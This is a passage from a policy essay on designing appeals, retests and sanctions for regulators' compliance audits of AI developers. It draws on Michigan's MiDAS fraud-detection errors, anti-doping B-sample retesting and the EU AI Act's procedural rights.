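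The best-known error figure for MiDAS is 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. The final review covered far more cases and found error rates of 85% for the computer alone and about 70% overall. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. This is the source of another error figure, 92%, but people who appeal aren't a random sample of the accused.

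Each of these figures is the share of accusations that reviewers rejected. To get the false-positive rate, we would also need to know how many honest claimants MiDAS had checked. A reversal didn't always mean the person had done nothing wrong. The agency says most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In the batch covered by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of reversals involved averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some may have been true accusations that it could no longer prove.

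The 44% reversal rate among cases with an investigator suggests that human review is weak when the reviewer starts from the computer's conclusion. The correction was also slow. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic findings. A frontier AI developer is unlikely to overlook a notice of violation, but a regulator that ran automated checks on thousands of small companies could easily repeat Michigan's mistake.

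### Replies, retests and courts

A regulator can offer review before it publishes a finding, through a new test, or in court. Each kind finds different mistakes.

| Form of review | Mistakes it can find | Mistakes it will probably miss | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply before publication | An overlooked document, the wrong model version | A biased test | Weeks |
| Independent retest | Bad luck in sampling, a faulty grader | A misreading of the law | Weeks or months |
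| Court or arbitration | A misreading of the law, a threshold nobody justified | Technical faults that neither side raises | Years, for many courts |

A right of reply is the cheapest way to correct a wrong finding. The developer sees the draft finding and the evidence, and has a fixed time to answer. This is enough to settle many disputes about missing reports, since the developer can produce the report. A reply is of little use if the notice doesn't state the grounds for the finding, which the plaintiffs said Michigan's questionnaires failed to do. Developers can also use the process to delay or soften a finding, as some can by using their right to redact assessors' reports. The regulator should therefore set a deadline and publish the developer's answer beside the finding, so that the developer can respond without being able to block publication.

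Anti-doping is the best-known example of a retest. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, officials divide an athlete's urine or blood between two bottles, A and B, and seal both. If A tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to open B and can attend the analysis. If B doesn't confirm the result, the positive finding falls. In 2006 the sprinter Marion Jones tested positive for the blood-boosting hormone EPO, and the authorities cleared her when the B sample came back negative. (The next year she admitted taking a steroid around the time of the 2000 Olympics, so winning a retest isn't proof of a clean record.)

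Testing an athlete's B sample can reveal a mix-up or a contaminated A bottle but not a badly chosen threshold, because both bottles hold the same fluid and the same laboratory normally tests them by the same method. An athlete can dispute the threshold at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears the facts afresh. In *Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013), both of an Estonian skier's samples were positive for growth hormone. The arbitrators accepted that the test was sound in principle and saw signs that he had used the drug. They still lifted his ban because the anti-doping authorities hadn't adequately justified the limits that separated a positive result from a natural one. An AI regulator should expect the same challenge if it can't explain how it measured its audit's false-positive rate.

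### What an AI retest needs

An auditor can copy the A and B samples used in sports drug testing by randomly dividing her test questions into two sets before she starts. She uses set A for the first test and seals set B. If the developer disputes the finding, it can inspect the set A questions that its model failed, and the reviewer retests the model on set B. Without a sealed set, either the developer would have to prepare its defence without seeing the evidence, or the retest would use questions that the developer could have trained its model to answer.

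The reviewer also needs the exact model that was audited. Developers update and retire models often, so a rule should require them to keep an exact copy, including the system's instructions, filters, tools and sampling settings, until the appeal period ends. The auditor should keep the original answers and the grader's verdicts. A second grader can then mark the old answers to check whether the first grader was wrong, without anyone having to run the model again.

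As with any two-stage test, a retest adds little if the second auditor is prone to the same errors as the first. If the accusation rests on grades from a language model, human reviewers should grade at least a sample of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts.

The regulator has to decide how to combine the results of the first test and the retest. In the earlier 400-trial test, a cut-off of 30 failures led to an accusation 1.9% of the time for a model exactly at the 5% limit and 67% of the time for one with an 8% failure rate. If the auditor copies the anti-doping rule and upholds the accusation only when the retest also produces at least 30 failures, the chance of a false accusation falls to 0.04%, but the chance of catching the violator falls to 45%. If she instead upholds it when the two tests together produce at least 54 failures in 800 trials, the chances are about 0.6% and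 66%. Adding the results removes about two-thirds of the false accusations and still catches nearly as many violators. Requiring 30 failures in each test makes sense only when the sanction is very harmful.

A dispute in November 2026 shows what happens without these preparations. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The figure for Anthropic's Claude was one in three. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary web interface.

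If a law limited wrong answers, the right interface to test would depend on whom the law protected. Most voters use the website, but some use apps that other companies build through the developer interface. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want regulators to require explicit boundaries that cover interfaces, tools and model versions, and evidence that connects the tests to them. Their paper concerns AI systems that judge people, but the requirement suits audits of AI equally well. They also argue that a person shouldn't have to disprove an inference that the institution never supported. By the same logic, the auditor should have to show that her results apply to the product the rule covers.

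The nonprofit's web results answer Anthropic's objection well if the sample was large enough. With a different set of 200 questions on each interface and an error rate near one in three, the margin of error for the difference would be about nine percentage points, so the results could look "comparable" even if the true error rates differed by that much. A reviewer could narrow the margin by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day.

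Microsoft's Copilot, which gave wrong answers a quarter of the time, would be harder to retest. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so a new test could show only whether the current version complies. The auditor would also need to keep the original answer key, because a registration deadline that was correct in October is out of date after the election.

### Developers' rights under the AI Act

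Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and tell the company its remedies and the deadlines for using them. Before acting, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

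Ten working days is enough to find a missing document, and probably to rerun 400 automated trials. Recruiting independent experts and having them grade thousands of answers would take longer, so a developer facing a complex finding would need an extension.

Article 101 also requires the European Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer before imposing a fine. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months, and can appeal further to the Court of Justice on points of law. The General Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Like Shavell's fee, the risk of an increase discourages providers with weak cases more than those with strong ones.

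EU judges usually leave the Commission some room for technical judgement, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that they must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusions. A developer could use that ruling to challenge an automated grader whose error rates nobody had measured, but it would need access to the grader's verdicts and settings. The Commission's draft procedural rules should therefore guarantee access to the test records as well as the final scores.

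Courts can take more than a decade to overturn a fine. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. An AI developer would probably replace a disputed model many times in that period, so a reply and a retest are the only reviews likely to correct a market restriction while the model still has much commercial value.

### Sanctions during an appeal

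If a sanction takes effect immediately, a wrongly accused developer bears it until it wins its appeal. But if every appeal suspends the sanction, violators will appeal to gain time. Suppose a restriction would stop a product that earns $2 million a day. Suspending the restriction for a year is worth $730 million to the developer, even if it is certain to lose the appeal. Automatic suspension would therefore remove the separation between the wrongly and the rightly accused on which Shavell's model depends.

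A simple compromise for fines is to have the developer pay the money into a protected account or give a bank guarantee, which the regulator collects, with interest, only if the appeal fails. EU law leaves sanctions in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends them, but the Commission ordinarily accepts a bank guarantee for competition fines. A large company can usually bear this arrangement for a few years, but poorer people may not be able to wait for a refund. One of the Michigan plaintiffs said that a false finding had led to her eviction, and another said that one had driven her into bankruptcy.

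When one faulty method produces many findings, suspending them together is much quicker than waiting for each person to appeal. In Michigan, a federal judge ordered the state to halt collection in all the disputed MiDAS cases until staff had reviewed and affirmed each finding (Associated Press, 2017). In a later case about pandemic benefits, a court paused some collections until it approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

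A restriction on a dangerous model needs the opposite default. Suppose the evidence makes a violation 79% probable, as in the audits after appeal. Keeping the restriction for another month would cost a compliant developer $60 million, and lifting it would let a violator's model do $100 million of harm. The expected cost of keeping it is 21% of $60 million, or about $13 million, compared with $79 million for lifting it. The restriction should stay, but the regulator should speed up the retest, because a compliant developer loses $2 million each day of delay. If the violation would do only $10 million of harm, lifting the restriction would be better.

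Nobody can suspend publicity once it has begun. Unless the public needs an immediate warning, the regulator should therefore hear the developer's reply and finish any quick retest before naming the developer. If it later withdraws the finding, it should announce the withdrawal as prominently as the accusation.

### Challenging a clearance

If only accused developers can appeal, appeals cannot correct missed violations. In the 2,000 audits, 20 violators escaped the first test, and eight more escaped by winning their appeals. Legal systems differ on whether the accusing side can also appeal. Chopard and colleagues note that prosecutors in France can appeal against acquittals for serious crimes, whereas the American rule against double jeopardy forbids such appeals.

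The case for letting complainants challenge a clearance is stronger when the product is still on sale, because users remain exposed to it. But unlimited challenges would produce many false accusations. The first audit cleared 1,825 developers, 20 of whom had broken the rule. If complainants could force a second audit of all 1,825, with the same error rates and errors independent of the first audit's, it would catch 16 violators and accuse about 90 compliant developers.

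Requiring new evidence before re-examining a cleared developer would make new accusations more likely to be true. Suppose complainants can produce such evidence against half of the 20 missed violators and 2% of the compliant developers. The regulator would re-examine about 46 developers, catch eight violators and wrongly accuse about two compliant developers. Roughly 80% of the new accusations would be true. The evidence could be an internal log from a whistleblower or a test on an interface that the first auditor had ignored. A rival's opinion that the auditor was too lenient shouldn't be enough.

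The AI Act lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the AI Office, but it gives them no specific right to appeal if the office clears the provider. To challenge the outcome under the EU courts' general rules, they would have to show that there was a binding decision and that it concerned them directly and individually, which outsiders often can't do. The AI Office could still publish its reasons for closing a case and promise to reopen it when someone brings new evidence. It should extend that promise to users and researchers, because a company that depends on a developer's model may hesitate to complain.
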